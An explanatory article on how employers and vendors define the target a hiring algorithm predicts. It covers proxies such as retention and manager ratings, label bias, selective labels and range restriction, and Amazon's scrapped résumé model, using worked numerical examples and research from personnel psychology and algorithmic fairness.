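# Choosing what a hiring algorithm should predict: how "a good hire" is turned into a measurable target

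## What does a hiring algorithm predict, and who decides?

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters people who apply for a job. Employers use it to hire faster and, they hope, better. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into four stages: sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (choosing whom to interview), interviewing, and selection (deciding who gets an offer). During screening, a low score can end an application before anyone at the company has met the applicant.

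Employers want good hires, but personnel files don't directly record whether a hire was good. They contain start and leaving dates, managers' ratings, sales totals and interview results. A model can learn to predict one of these or a combination of them. The outcome its builders choose is called the prediction target, or target for short. The target is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly. It may leave out parts of good work, which psychologists call criterion deficiency, or include things unrelated to good work, which they call criterion contamination.

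### From personnel file to interview list

Maria, an invented applicant, wants to sell broadband contracts at a call centre. Long before she applies, the company or its supplier assembles training records. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) describe these as a spreadsheet in which each row represents someone the firm hired in the past. Some columns record how that person did on the job, and the rest record what the firm knew from the application.

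Suppose there are 600 rows, one per person hired, and the builders choose as their target whether a new hire was still at the company after twelve months. Each person then has a label, the recorded value of the target, which here is yes or no. The application columns supply the features, the information about an applicant that the model uses to predict the target. For a call centre, these might be years of sales work and answers to a questionnaire.

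A training procedure then looks for the combination of features that best separates the yes rows from the no rows. Kleinberg and colleagues call this procedure the trainer and its product the screener, and they think people too often confuse the two. The trainer uses past employees' records to build the screener, which is then used to assess Maria. People choose the rows, the target and the available features. The trainer then uses the data to determine which features count. If left-handed and right-handed police officers perform alike in the records, handedness gets no weight. Before using the screener, the builders should test it on rows they held back from training, because a model can fit patterns that appear in its training records only by chance.

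Maria fills in the form and the screener gives her a score of 0.64. Roughly, this means that among past hires with answers like hers, 64 in 100 lasted the year. The score does not estimate how many contracts she would sell. The company has set a cut-off of 0.60, so her name goes on a list from which a recruiter decides whom to call. With a score of 0.58, she would probably have received a rejection email.

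How much the recruiter's review adds depends partly on what the algorithm is trained to predict. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) analyzes a theoretical case in which a firm must choose between two screening algorithms that predict about equally well. The firm should choose the one whose scores correlate less with the hiring manager's own assessments, because those scores carry information the manager does not already have. Training a model directly on managers' scores maximizes that correlation, so a manager who then reviews the shortlist largely repeats the managerial judgment already in the scores.

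### Seven places to find a label

The twelve-month mark is one of several points at which the company could have collected its labels. In rough order of time:

| Target | Where the label comes from | Who has one |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | A recruiter reading applications | Everyone the recruiter considered |
| Passed the interview | The interviewers | People who had an interview |
| Offered the job | The hiring manager | People who reached the final decision |
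| Started | The employer's offer and the applicant's acceptance | People with an offer |
| Stayed | The employee's choice to leave, or the employer's to dismiss | People who started |
| Rated | A manager at review time | Employees still there at the review |
| Produced | A sales ledger or production log | Employees whose output someone counts |

On online job platforms, early labels such as clicks are frequent but weak evidence, while offers and successful hires are sparse and arrive late, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems. A missing early label is also hard to interpret. Someone who never applied may not have seen the advertisement, may not have wanted the job, may have expected a rejection, or may have been unsuitable.

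The last column of the table shrinks further down because job outcomes exist only for people the firm hired, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Builders cope with this in some awkward ways, and *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes two common ones. A builder can predict the recruiter's decision to interview, which exists for every applicant. Or the builder can predict the likelihood of being hired and enter a zero for everyone who had no interview, which records those people as failures in the training data and in effect assumes they had little potential. Zhao and Wei list coding unobserved outcomes as negative among the failures that an evaluation should catch.

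A later target is not necessarily more objective. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most important way a model can inadvertently disadvantage a group is by predicting a human judgement, such as a past hiring decision, a manager's assessment or a customer rating. So "rated" has the same problem as "shortlisted", although the rating may come a year or more later. Even a production log can reflect a disadvantage. Women may produce less at a firm that is hostile to them, and a model trained on that firm's data will predict that they will continue to produce less. The model cannot estimate what would happen if the firm treated women better.

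One target can also affect another. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that a poor evaluation can lead to dismissal, which shortens the recorded stay, and that length of stay is a key target for sourcing and screening algorithms. A manager's opinion can therefore influence a model even when its builders believed they had avoided opinions.

### "Good" is a definition

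*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by the American scholars Barocas and Selbst (2014), is the standard account of why choosing what a hiring algorithm predicts is not a purely technical matter. It starts from the fact that a computer needs a question about a measurable quantity. "Find me good employees" is not such a question, so somebody has to translate it. "Good" might mean selling above some monthly threshold, finishing a task within a certain time, or staying for more than a set number of weeks. The builders may also drop the threshold and predict the number itself, so that they can rank people instead of sorting them into two groups. These are all reasonable definitions, and many others are possible.

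Annual review grades are meant to cover the whole job, but Barocas and Selbst argue that a model trained to predict them inherits the definition of a good employee already built into the review form. Human graders may also apply that definition inconsistently. Barocas and Selbst consider the definition at least as dangerous as the misclassifications that critics usually worry about. A model can predict its target very well and still serve the employer badly or exclude a group for no good reason.

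*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adds that different definitions of a good hire affect legally protected groups differently, often in ways that are not obvious. An employer that wants to avoid harming these groups therefore has to estimate the effect while it is still choosing the definition.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department that wants to hire good officers. Some of its past officers were good at making arrests, and others at developing rapport with the community. If the department makes arrests the target, the model will rank applicants who are likely to make many arrests highest, and over time the force will fill up with such officers.

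The definition of a good hire can decide who gets the job. Suppose a model scores two applicants from 0 to 100, predicting 80 for arrests and 40 for rapport for Adams, and 50 and 75 for Baker. Adams ranks first if the target is arrests, and Baker if it is rapport. In an index that combines the two, Adams leads only if arrests carry more than about 54 per cent of the weight. How much weight arrests should carry depends on what the department, or the town, wants its police to do, and data about policing can't determine that.

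Output can be hard to define even for simpler jobs. For a shop cashier, Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether it means a till that balances, punctuality, customers who return, or total sales. For a data-entry clerk, the amount of data entered seems an obvious measure, but a firm might choose hours at work because an idle computer is a wasted resource. Differences in home life may produce a gap between men and women in hours worked, so choosing hours could favour men. An employer could do this deliberately and cite idle computers as a respectable reason.

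Kleinberg and colleagues think this counts in favour of using algorithms, provided that the firm keeps records. A hiring manager also has some idea of a good worker, but may be unable to state it, even when trying to be honest. With a model, an outsider can look up the target and ask whether it was sensible. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, similarly argues that formalisation is a chance to bring the beliefs and goals behind a project into the open. The condition about records is important because, if the employer and its supplier keep the target private, applicants and courts are not much better off than they were with a manager who couldn't explain the choice.

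### Two numbers that move with the target

Personnel psychologists check a selection method by comparing its scores with a criterion, their word for the measure of job success. The correlation between the two is the validity coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Here are five invented sales staff whom a firm scored as applicants and then followed:

| Score at application | Monthly sales (thousands) | Months in the job |
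|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 12 |

The score's validity coefficient is 0.8 for sales, which is very high, but −0.3 for months in the job, meaning that people with better scores tended to leave sooner. Five people are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for five thousand. A vendor's claim that its test is "valid" therefore means little unless the vendor names the criterion.

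The other thing to check is adverse impact, which occurs when a selection practice selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another, whatever anyone intended. The usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives an example in which 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants succeed, a ratio of 67/90, or 0.74. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb, not a legal test.

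The ratio does not account for chance. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67 at both firms. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the same rule would have shown adverse impact against men.

The impact ratio also changes with the target. If 100 men and 100 women apply to the data-entry firm, a model built to predict the amount of data entered might pass 40 men and 38 women, a ratio of 0.95. With the same applicants, a model built to predict hours at work might pass 46 men and 32 women, a ratio of 0.70.

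### Who makes the choice

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues tried to find out how companies that sell screening tools handle these questions. They started with 322 recruitment firms and excluded those that had no English-language website, did no assessment at the screening stage, had no obvious predictive technology or revealed too little. They then read everything on the public websites of the remaining 18 vendors, including white papers and webinars. The study therefore covers only what vendors chose to disclose at the time, and they may have done more in private.

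Eight of the 18 vendors built assessments from data on the client's own past and current employees. The client generally chose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or how long people stayed. Other vendors had more say in what was predicted. Some kept a fixed list of competencies, had an expert judge which ones a job required, and used a custom formula to combine an applicant's scores into a "fit" score. One firm, 8 and Above, profiled more than 60 traits from a 30-second video and also reported a single score tailored to the client. In products like these, the target can come from someone's judgment about the job instead of a recorded outcome. Traits are also hard to measure, because a model that measures "grit" has to learn from some other test of grit, and different tests of the same trait do not agree perfectly.

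The main constraint on the choice of target is often what data the employer has. Raghavan and colleagues note that many companies keep no comprehensive, accessible data on performance, so the person building the model may have to use whatever exists. A client may care most about how staff treat customers, but that cannot be the target if nobody has recorded it. Raghavan and colleagues studied websites, which cannot show how often missing data limits the choice.

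Some employers define a good hire by picking out current employees they consider good, rather than by naming an outcome. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents an interactive simulator of the effects of choosing different targets, recommends that these employers consult several managers, or use several performance measures, and try different weightings, each of which produces a different target. In one of the simulator's examples, changing which characteristics mattered moved the median score of American candidates from about 0.57 to 0.63. Good & Co., a vendor in the 2019 study, advertised its assessments as a way to "[r]eplicate your top performers". Predicting success from current staff makes a model favour people who resemble them. Amazon's abandoned résumé model is often used to illustrate this risk.

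Raghavan and colleagues are fairly forgiving about this. They doubt that anyone could define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one, and they note the vendors' reply that human hiring has the same problems of subjective evaluation and skewed history. The vendors' lack of disclosure is harder to excuse. Fifteen vendors at least mentioned bias, and seven discussed compliance or adverse impact in their own products. Those that made concrete claims all referred to equal selection rates, but the websites generally left it unclear whether or how the vendors had validated their models.

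By September 2026, when Zhao and Wei made their last update, the software had spread to more of the hiring process. Of the 40 works they coded, 24 still take the traditional approach of making predictions over a fixed set of candidates or jobs. Six are closer to agents, systems that keep track of a case, use tools and choose their own next step. Zhao and Wei picked these works as representative, so the counts don't measure market share.

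On large platforms, labels often come from users' behaviour. One 2025 talent-search system in the review learned from click-through rates, conversion rates and the relevance of résumés, and in a live test it raised click-through conversion by 17.29 per cent. Zhao and Wei accept such results as strong evidence that a marketplace works better, but say they do not validate the quality of selection. The platform, rather than the employer using the ranking, chooses the target, and the platform's users supply the labels by clicking.

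With agents, much of the work of defining a good hire happens in the request. In a worked example from the review, a recruiter asks for a "senior retrieval engineer", and the system splits this into production experience with retrieval systems, a preference for multilingual work, and an unclear location requirement. The software could then turn the preference or the unclear requirement into a hard exclusion that no person decided on. Zhao and Wei want a reviewer to approve the list of criteria before the search starts. They also find that none of the 40 works establishes that a system can safely make the final employment decision by itself.

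## How can a recorded outcome differ from being a good hire?

Personnel psychologists call the difficulty of measuring job success the criterion problem. They check a selection method against a criterion, or measure of job success, so the check is only as good as that measure. An early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, mentions an investigation that its organisers had to abandon "for lack of a sound criterion". It advises investigators to consider the criterion early, because their choice of tests will partly depend on it. In *The Criterion Problem*, Austin and Villanova (1992) follow the subject from 1917 onwards and point out that people differ in several aspects of how they do a job, and that criteria are attempts to capture those differences.

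### The ultimate criterion

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces used psychological tests to decide which recruits to train as pilots, navigators and bombardiers. Thorndike (1947) reports in *Problems and Techniques* that finding something to check the tests against was the programme's most fundamental problem and probably its most difficult. Robert Thorndike, the report's editor and main author, based his 1949 textbook, *Personnel selection; test and measurement techniques*, on it.

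Thorndike uses the term "ultimate criterion" for the final goal of selecting or training someone. For a bombardier, it might be that every bomb dropped in combat lands as precisely as possible on its target. This goal is incomplete, because a bombardier also had to fire a gun. A complete ultimate criterion would usually have several parts.

Researchers can rarely, if ever, measure the ultimate goal of selection directly. In the wartime programme for selecting aircrew, combat records reached the psychologists late in the war and were patchy and inconsistent, so the programme relied mostly on earlier measures. Thorndike calls the earliest of these, such as whether a trainee got through primary flying school, immediate criteria. He calls later ones, such as a gunnery score in advanced training, intermediate criteria. He counts even a superior officer's rating from the combat zone as intermediate,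 because the aim was to find men who performed well, and a high rating is only an indication of that.

In principle, researchers can test an intermediate criterion by correlating it with the ultimate one. Without a measure of the ultimate criterion, they can only correlate intermediate criteria with each other, and Thorndike admits that it was then not always clear which measure was the standard and which was being tested. There is no higher standard for testing the ultimate criterion itself, so people have to choose it by reasoning about what the job is for, which he says can involve "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching".

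Maria's call centre is in a similar position. It records whether a new hire lasts twelve months, which is an intermediate criterion, and has no record of anything more final.

Psychologists have often remarked on how little attention this gets. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, observed that their colleagues treated validation almost as a trademark of the profession but put little effort into working out how to build the criteria they validated against. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) quoted a 1957 remark by the psychologist Wherry as still apt: "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully". One unsettled question was whether a criterion should have a single dimension. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching note from SIOP, the professional society for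 industrial and organizational psychology, gives a more positive account of the state of the theory, but warns that a selection method may improve results in one part of an organisation and harm them in another.

### Deficiency, contamination and chance

Suppose the call centre made first-month sales its target. Sales figures leave out whether customers understood what they were buying, so the target is deficient. They also depend on which list of phone numbers a new hire receives, which has nothing to do with how good she is, so the target is contaminated. One month's sales also depend a good deal on luck.

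Luck is the least harmful of these differences if there is enough data. Thorndike describes an experiment in which about a hundred student bombardiers each dropped some 70 bombs on a desert target, under conditions that the researchers controlled as far as they could. The measure was objective and closely related to the job, but a student's accuracy on odd-numbered missions correlated only 0.05 with his accuracy on even-numbered ones, and no other comparison in the experiment gave a correlation above 0.18. A measure this unreliable weakens every correlation calculated with it. Researchers can partly compensate by studying more people, because chance errors have no consistent direction.

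More data does not correct contamination. In another of Thorndike's examples, a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school well but be useless for choosing gunners who can hit targets in combat. Data on ten times as many trainees would give a more precise estimate of how vocabulary relates to grades, but the test would still be useless for choosing gunners. More data does not correct deficiency either, because a model cannot learn to predict a part of the job that never affects the label. Even highly reliable ratings can be contaminated, since two managers who share a prejudice can agree closely about an employee.

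Contamination matters most for fairness when it differs between groups. Thorndike's example is a set of flying schools, some of which failed trainees more readily than others. If men with high and low test scores were spread evenly across the schools, the difference in standards would only add noise to the results. But if researchers compared two training methods and each school used only one, they could not separate the effect of the method from the strictness of the school. Similarly, when a firm has one harsh branch manager, the harshness acts like noise if the branches employ a similar mix of people. But if most of the women work at that branch, women's labels will be too low on average across the firm. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) gives length of employment as an example of a label that can reflect historical or structural conditions instead of job performance.

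### A label that runs low for one group

Researchers on algorithmic fairness write this down as a sum:

label = true quality + group-linked error + noise

The group-linked error, known in this literature as label bias, does not average out to zero as the noise does. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses a version of this sum for admissions scores. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a related situation, in which a recruiting committee's estimates of applicants' potential are skewed against one group.

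A small error of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. True quality has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The labels are correct for group A but 0.3 too low for everyone in group B. For simplicity, there is no noise, and the model predicts each person's label perfectly. The employer selects the 200 people with the highest predictions, the top 10 per cent.

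To select exactly 200 people, the employer needs a cut-off label of about 1.146. In group A, 12.6 per cent of people have a true quality above that. Someone in group B needs a true quality of 1.446 to get the same label, and only 7.4 per cent reach it. The employer therefore selects 126 people from A and 74 from B, an impact ratio of 0.59. With correct labels, it would have selected 100 from each.

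The 26 people from B who lose their places have a true quality between 1.28 and 1.45. The 26 from A who replace them have a true quality between 1.15 and 1.28, so the employer ends up with slightly worse hires. The gap between the two groups' labels would be easy to overlook, since a random member of B would still have a higher label than a random member of A about 42 per cent of the time. The same error has a larger effect when the employer is more selective. The ratio is 0.79 if the employer takes the top half of applicants and 0.45 if it takes the top 1 per cent.

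Leaving group membership out of the features may not prevent this. Islev and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores by an average of *b* points, lowered women's by the same average, and trained models on the altered scores. The models received no gender field and worked mainly from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text.

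The embeddings contained gender anyway. Given one man and one woman, a simple model could tell from the embeddings which was which 99.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the gender cues in an application from female to male, the estimated probability that the applicant was a man rose by 91 percentage points on average. According to their formula, the altered labels give the male version an added advantage of 2*b* times this change, or about 1.8 points when *b* is 1 point.

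Islev and colleagues then simulated admitting the top 20 per cent. As they increased *b*, the share of women among those admitted fell, reaching practically zero when *b* was 2.5 points. They chose the size of the error themselves, so this is evidence of how a model picks up label bias, but not of how much bias real admissions scores contain. They also found that a gender gap in predictions could have causes other than a wrong label. When they trained a model on the original scores, it favoured the female version of an application by 0.67 points. One explanation they offer is that the embeddings missed some relevant information correlated with gender, so the model used gender cues instead.

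The best-known case of label bias comes from health care. Obermeyer and co-authors studied software that predicted patients' future medical costs as a proxy for how much care they would need. As Islev and colleagues summarise it, White patients cost more on average than equally sick Black patients. A model could therefore predict costs accurately and still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

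### Why tests on the same labels miss the error

Testing a model on held-back rows does not catch label bias, because the labels in those rows contain the same error.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that tries to be careful but still confuses performance review scores with the quality of its employees. It trains a model to predict the scores from résumés, then runs standard fairness tests on held-back data. These tests only compare the model's predictions with the review scores. If reviewers underrate one group, the model can pass every test that treats the reviews as the truth.

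The example with groups A and B makes the problem visible, because there the true quality is known:

| Check | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting the label | 0 | 0 |
| Selected, among people whose label is in the overall top 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Selected, among people whose true quality is in the overall top 10% | 100% | 74% |

An auditor could calculate the first two rows from the firm's data, and both look perfect. Only the third row shows that the model passes over a quarter of the best people in group B, and the auditor could not calculate that row from the same data.

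The impact ratio does better in one respect: it uses no labels, only the numbers of people selected, so the auditor would see 0.59. The employer could correctly reply that group B has lower labels, and the ratio cannot show whether those labels are wrong. Fawkes and colleagues compared several fairness measures using sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far a result could move if the data contained a given amount of error. Comparisons of selection rates were the least sensitive to such error, and measures of whether the people a model approves turn out equally well in each group were the most sensitive.

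Label bias also complicates the common claim that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always accuracy at predicting a chosen output, so the claim depends on whether that output is the right one. In the example, adding 0.3 to every prediction for group B would make the model worse at predicting the labels, but it would lead the employer to select exactly the right 200 people. If the labels had been correct, the same adjustment would have been a real loss of accuracy. The employer cannot tell from the training data which situation it is in. It needs other evidence, such as a second measure of performance that does not share the error.

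### People who have no label

Personnel psychologists were dealing with one consequence of the selective labels problem, which they call range restriction, long before computer scientists named the problem. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will vary little, so the correlation between score and performance will be lower among employees than it would be among all applicants.

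The Air Forces could measure how much lower a test's validity appears among men who meet the entry standards, because they once sent 1,036 men into pilot training regardless of their test results. Only 136 of them would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. A composite aptitude score, on a scale from 1 to 9, had a validity coefficient of 0.64 in the whole group but 0.18 among those 136. For a test of mechanical principles, the coefficient fell from 0.44 to 0.03, so a psychologist with data on only the 136 men might have rejected the test. Thorndike warns against relying on the exact figures because the group is small, but he considers the drop decidedly large.

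Statisticians can correct for range restriction. In the simplest case, the firm selected people on the score itself, and the formula is:

R = *kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among the people hired, *k* is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. If *r* is 0.25 and *k* is 2, R is about 0.46.

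The correction assumes that the criterion works the same way for the people the firm rejected. Thorndike doubted this. When the Air Forces sent only men with higher aptitude into training, they still pressed the schools to fail the usual proportion. He suspected that failure then depended increasingly on things other than flying ability, so passing or failing no longer measured the same thing as before.

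Some people are missing from the data because they never applied. Fawkes and colleagues point out that women may learn not to apply to a firm with a history of discrimination. The firm's hiring could then look fair when its hires are compared with its applicants, because the women it would have rejected stayed away. They conclude that anyone testing a model has to say which population the test is about, and that no single population suits every case.

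### When a manager's bias is reversed

A model trained on a biased employer's records can copy the bias or, under certain conditions, reverse it. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows mathematically that the result depends on the target the model is trained to predict.

Suppose five white and five Black applicants have identical CVs. A manager interviews them all and correctly forecasts how productive each would be. In both groups the forecasts are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The manager is prejudiced and hires white applicants who reach 50 but Black applicants only if they reach 70. The firm's records contain each applicant's CV and race, but not the manager's impressions from the interview. A model trained on these records could have any of three targets:

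| Target | People in the training data | Prediction, white applicant | Prediction, Black applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Only those hired | 65 | 75 |
| Hired or not | All applicants | 80% | 40% |
| Productivity, counted as zero for people not hired | All applicants | 52 | 30 |

With productivity as the target, the model favours the Black applicant, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. The firm hired only the two strongest Black candidates, so Black employees in the records did better than would be expected from their CVs alone. If the manager had required 50 from everybody, both predictions would have been 65. The other two targets produce bias inheritance, the authors' term for what happens when the manager's decision becomes part of the label. The third target uses the practice, mentioned earlier, of recording people without an outcome as failures.

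The model is still inaccurate despite the reversal. All five applicants average 60 in either group, so both productivity predictions are too high, and the prediction for Black applicants is further off. Rambachan and Roth claim only that the model treats the group the manager was biased against more favourably than it would if the manager had been unbiased. By the same logic, if an employer deliberately set a lower threshold for a group, a model trained on the outcomes could treat that group less favourably.

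The result depends on four assumptions. Labels must exist only for the people selected. The manager must also use relevant information that the records lack, or nothing would make the Black employees better than their CVs suggest. The prejudice must work like a penalty that the manager applies when considering someone from the group. Rambachan and Roth warn that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on forecasts that are noisier for one group, might lead to different results. Finally, the builders must train the model without correcting for the people who have no labels.

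The reversal also requires that the model can use race or infer it from other features, a condition that is hard to meet in hiring. In the example the CVs are identical, so a model without access to race would predict about 68 for everyone and the reversal would disappear. In more complicated cases, Rambachan and Roth find that the effect can go in either direction.

The other assumption is that the firm measures the outcome without bias. If the outcome is a rating from the same prejudiced manager, the measurement is probably biased too. Suppose he rates Black employees 10 points too low. The model then predicts 65 for both applicants, because the two errors happen to cancel out. If he rates them 15 points too low, the white applicant is ahead, 65 to 60. An employer would need to know the size of both errors to predict which group its model will favor.

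Rambachan and Roth tested their theory using New York's records of police stops of pedestrians from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some searches from the data to imitate officers with different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians, then trained models on what was left. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband rated fewer Black people as high risk. Models trained to predict the search itself, or trained on data that recorded unsearched people as carrying nothing, rated more of them as high risk. The simulation matches the theory, but the researchers built the bias into the data according to their own assumptions, so it doesn't show whether real hiring managers behave this way.

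### Is there a true value to miss?

Thorndike accepted a compromise criterion because researchers who waited for a wholly satisfactory one would probably never do any research. Fawkes and colleagues also say that using a proxy is often unavoidable. This is a good reason to use some proxy, but a much weaker reason to use whichever one the personnel system happens to export, since employers can usually record something else, even if that takes time and money.

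A deeper objection is that "true quality", a term in the formula for label bias, may not refer to anything. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, explain that formal models usually assume each applicant has a single hidden characteristic, such as being qualified or not, which the employer tries to guess. Research on algorithmic fairness typically treats that characteristic as fixed, while economists who study discrimination often treat it as something people invest in, depending on how they expect employers to respond. On the economists' view, a group that expects rejection may train less for the job, so the employer's low opinion of the group becomes self-fulfilling. True quality would still exist, but earlier hiring decisions would partly determine it.

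Fawkes and colleagues go further and describe employee quality as "multifaceted and socially constructed". Cofone makes a similar point about the outputs of models. A model may calculate how similar an applicant is to current employees, which is a matter of fact. When the employer uses that result to decide who will be a good employee, the decision is partly a judgement about what to value, like the police department's choice between arrests and rapport.

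A label can be biased only if there is some standard beyond the recorded outcome. Without one, a reviewer who marked women down would simply have a different idea of a good employee. Cofone assumes there is such a standard when he describes models that are accurate about a flawed variable but inaccurate about the characteristic that matters for the decision.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if "true quality" means quality according to a stated definition. The department first makes a value judgement about what it wants from its officers. How well each officer meets that definition is then a matter of fact, and the recorded label can be wrong. Thorndike's scheme works in much the same way. People choose the ultimate criterion by argument, then judge every other measure by how closely it follows that criterion.

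Researchers can find some errors without agreeing on what makes a good employee. Islev and colleagues measure bias by changing the name, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application and comparing the two predictions. If the scores differ, something other than the applicant's record caused the difference. The method works only for errors linked to signs the researchers can edit. It would not detect a review form that ignores how staff treat customers, because the omission would affect the male and female versions of an application equally.

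## What does a model learn from past hires and current staff?

Some employers have recorded no outcome that they would trust as a target, but every established employer has a list of people it has hired. A model can use that list to find applicants who resemble past hires. The label is then yes for people in that group and no for people outside it. What the model learns depends on who is in each group, but public accounts of hiring software often describe only one of them.

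### Three groups, three comparisons

"Trained on past employees" can refer to at least three targets:

| Target | Labelled yes | Labelled no | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was hired before | Past applicants whom the firm hired | Past applicants whom it rejected | The firm's earlier decisions |
| Works here now | Current employees | People outside the firm | Whatever led people to apply, get an offer, accept it and stay |
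| Is among our best people now | Employees whom the firm considers strong | The rest of the staff | Performance, as the firm judges it |

A model built to predict who was hired in the past copies the preferences of the people who did the hiring, which Rambachan and Roth call bias inheritance. The label "works here now" also reflects things no manager decided, such as who saw the job advertisement and who could put up with the shifts. Neither label contains much information about how well anyone works. The label "among our best people now" does, if the model compares strong employees with weaker ones. Builders may instead compare the strong employees with outsiders, which changes what the model learns.

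Suppose Maria's call centre has 200 employees and considers 50 of them its best. It knows whether each person grew up locally and whether a questionnaire rated them as patient:

| Group | Local | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 best employees | 60% | 70% |
| The other 150 employees | 60% | 30% |
| Rejected applicants | 30% | 40% |
| The general public | 10% | 40% |

Patience goes with good work here. Being local does not, and is common among the staff only because the company advertises in the local paper. Two people now apply: Clark, who is local and impatient, and Davis, who is patient and comes from elsewhere. If a model gives both sides of the comparison equal weight, and the two traits are unrelated within each group, the scores are:

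| Comparison | Clark | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| All staff against rejected applicants | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| All staff against the public | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Best staff against the public | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Best staff against other staff | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Only the last comparison ranks Davis first. Using the best employees instead of all employees narrows the gap, but Clark is still well ahead as long as the comparison group is the public.

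Comparing employees only with each other has a weakness too, because it misses qualities they all share. If all 200 speak fluent English, fluency cannot distinguish the best from the rest, so the model will give it no weight, even though some applicants may not be fluent. Comparing employees with outsiders would show that difference.

### Amazon's résumé models

The most famous case of a model learning from the wrong people is an experiment at Amazon. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on anonymous interviews with five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people worked on software to crawl the web and spot candidates worth recruiting. Some of the five said it rated candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products.

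A team at Amazon built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from patterns in résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to the company over ten years. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

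Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but according to Dastin's sources, the models might still have sorted people in other discriminatory ways. The software also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Retellings tend to leave out this more basic problem. Executives lost hope, and by the start of 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

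Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked. Both accounts could be true, depending on what "evaluate" means, and neither shows whether any woman missed out on a job because of the software.

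### What was the label?

Dastin doesn't state what the label was. Ten years of résumés can supply the training examples and their features, but someone has to add the labels. The models might have predicted who got a job, who got an interview, who did well later, or which profiles resembled the résumés already collected.

Later writers have filled this gap in different ways. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, treats the training data as Amazon's existing workforce, which would make the target something like "works here now". ERE (2022), a recruiting trade publication, describes software passing on the biases of previous hiring managers and recruiters, which would make the target "was hired before". Both readings are inferences, and either might be right.

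The choice between them matters because a mostly male set of résumés doesn't by itself explain the penalty on "women's". Suppose that 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply, that 100 of the women use the word, and that the company hires 5 per cent of every group, including 5 of those 100 women. Nothing in that data would lead a model that compares hired applicants with rejected ones to penalise the word. The model could learn to penalise it if the company had hired women at a lower rate, or if by chance it had hired few of those 100.

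Now suppose that the model learns to tell Amazon's past applicants from profiles on the web, half of which belong to women. If women in both groups use the word equally often, it appears on 1 per cent of the applicants' résumés but on 5 per cent of the web profiles. Its presence then cuts the odds that a profile belongs with Amazon's applicants by a factor of five. When the target is likeness to past applicants, women's smaller share of those applicants is enough to cause this, even though the company treated men and women alike.

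Another detail, however, suggests that the models compared applicants with each other. They gave little weight to skills that were common across IT applicants, such as writing computer code. A skill that nearly every applicant lists doesn't help distinguish between them, but it should have counted heavily in a comparison with the general public. The low weight on coding might also help explain the unqualified recommendations, since a model that ignores coding will do badly when it searches among people who can't code. But builders sometimes reduce the weight of common words before training, in which case the low weight isn't evidence about the label.

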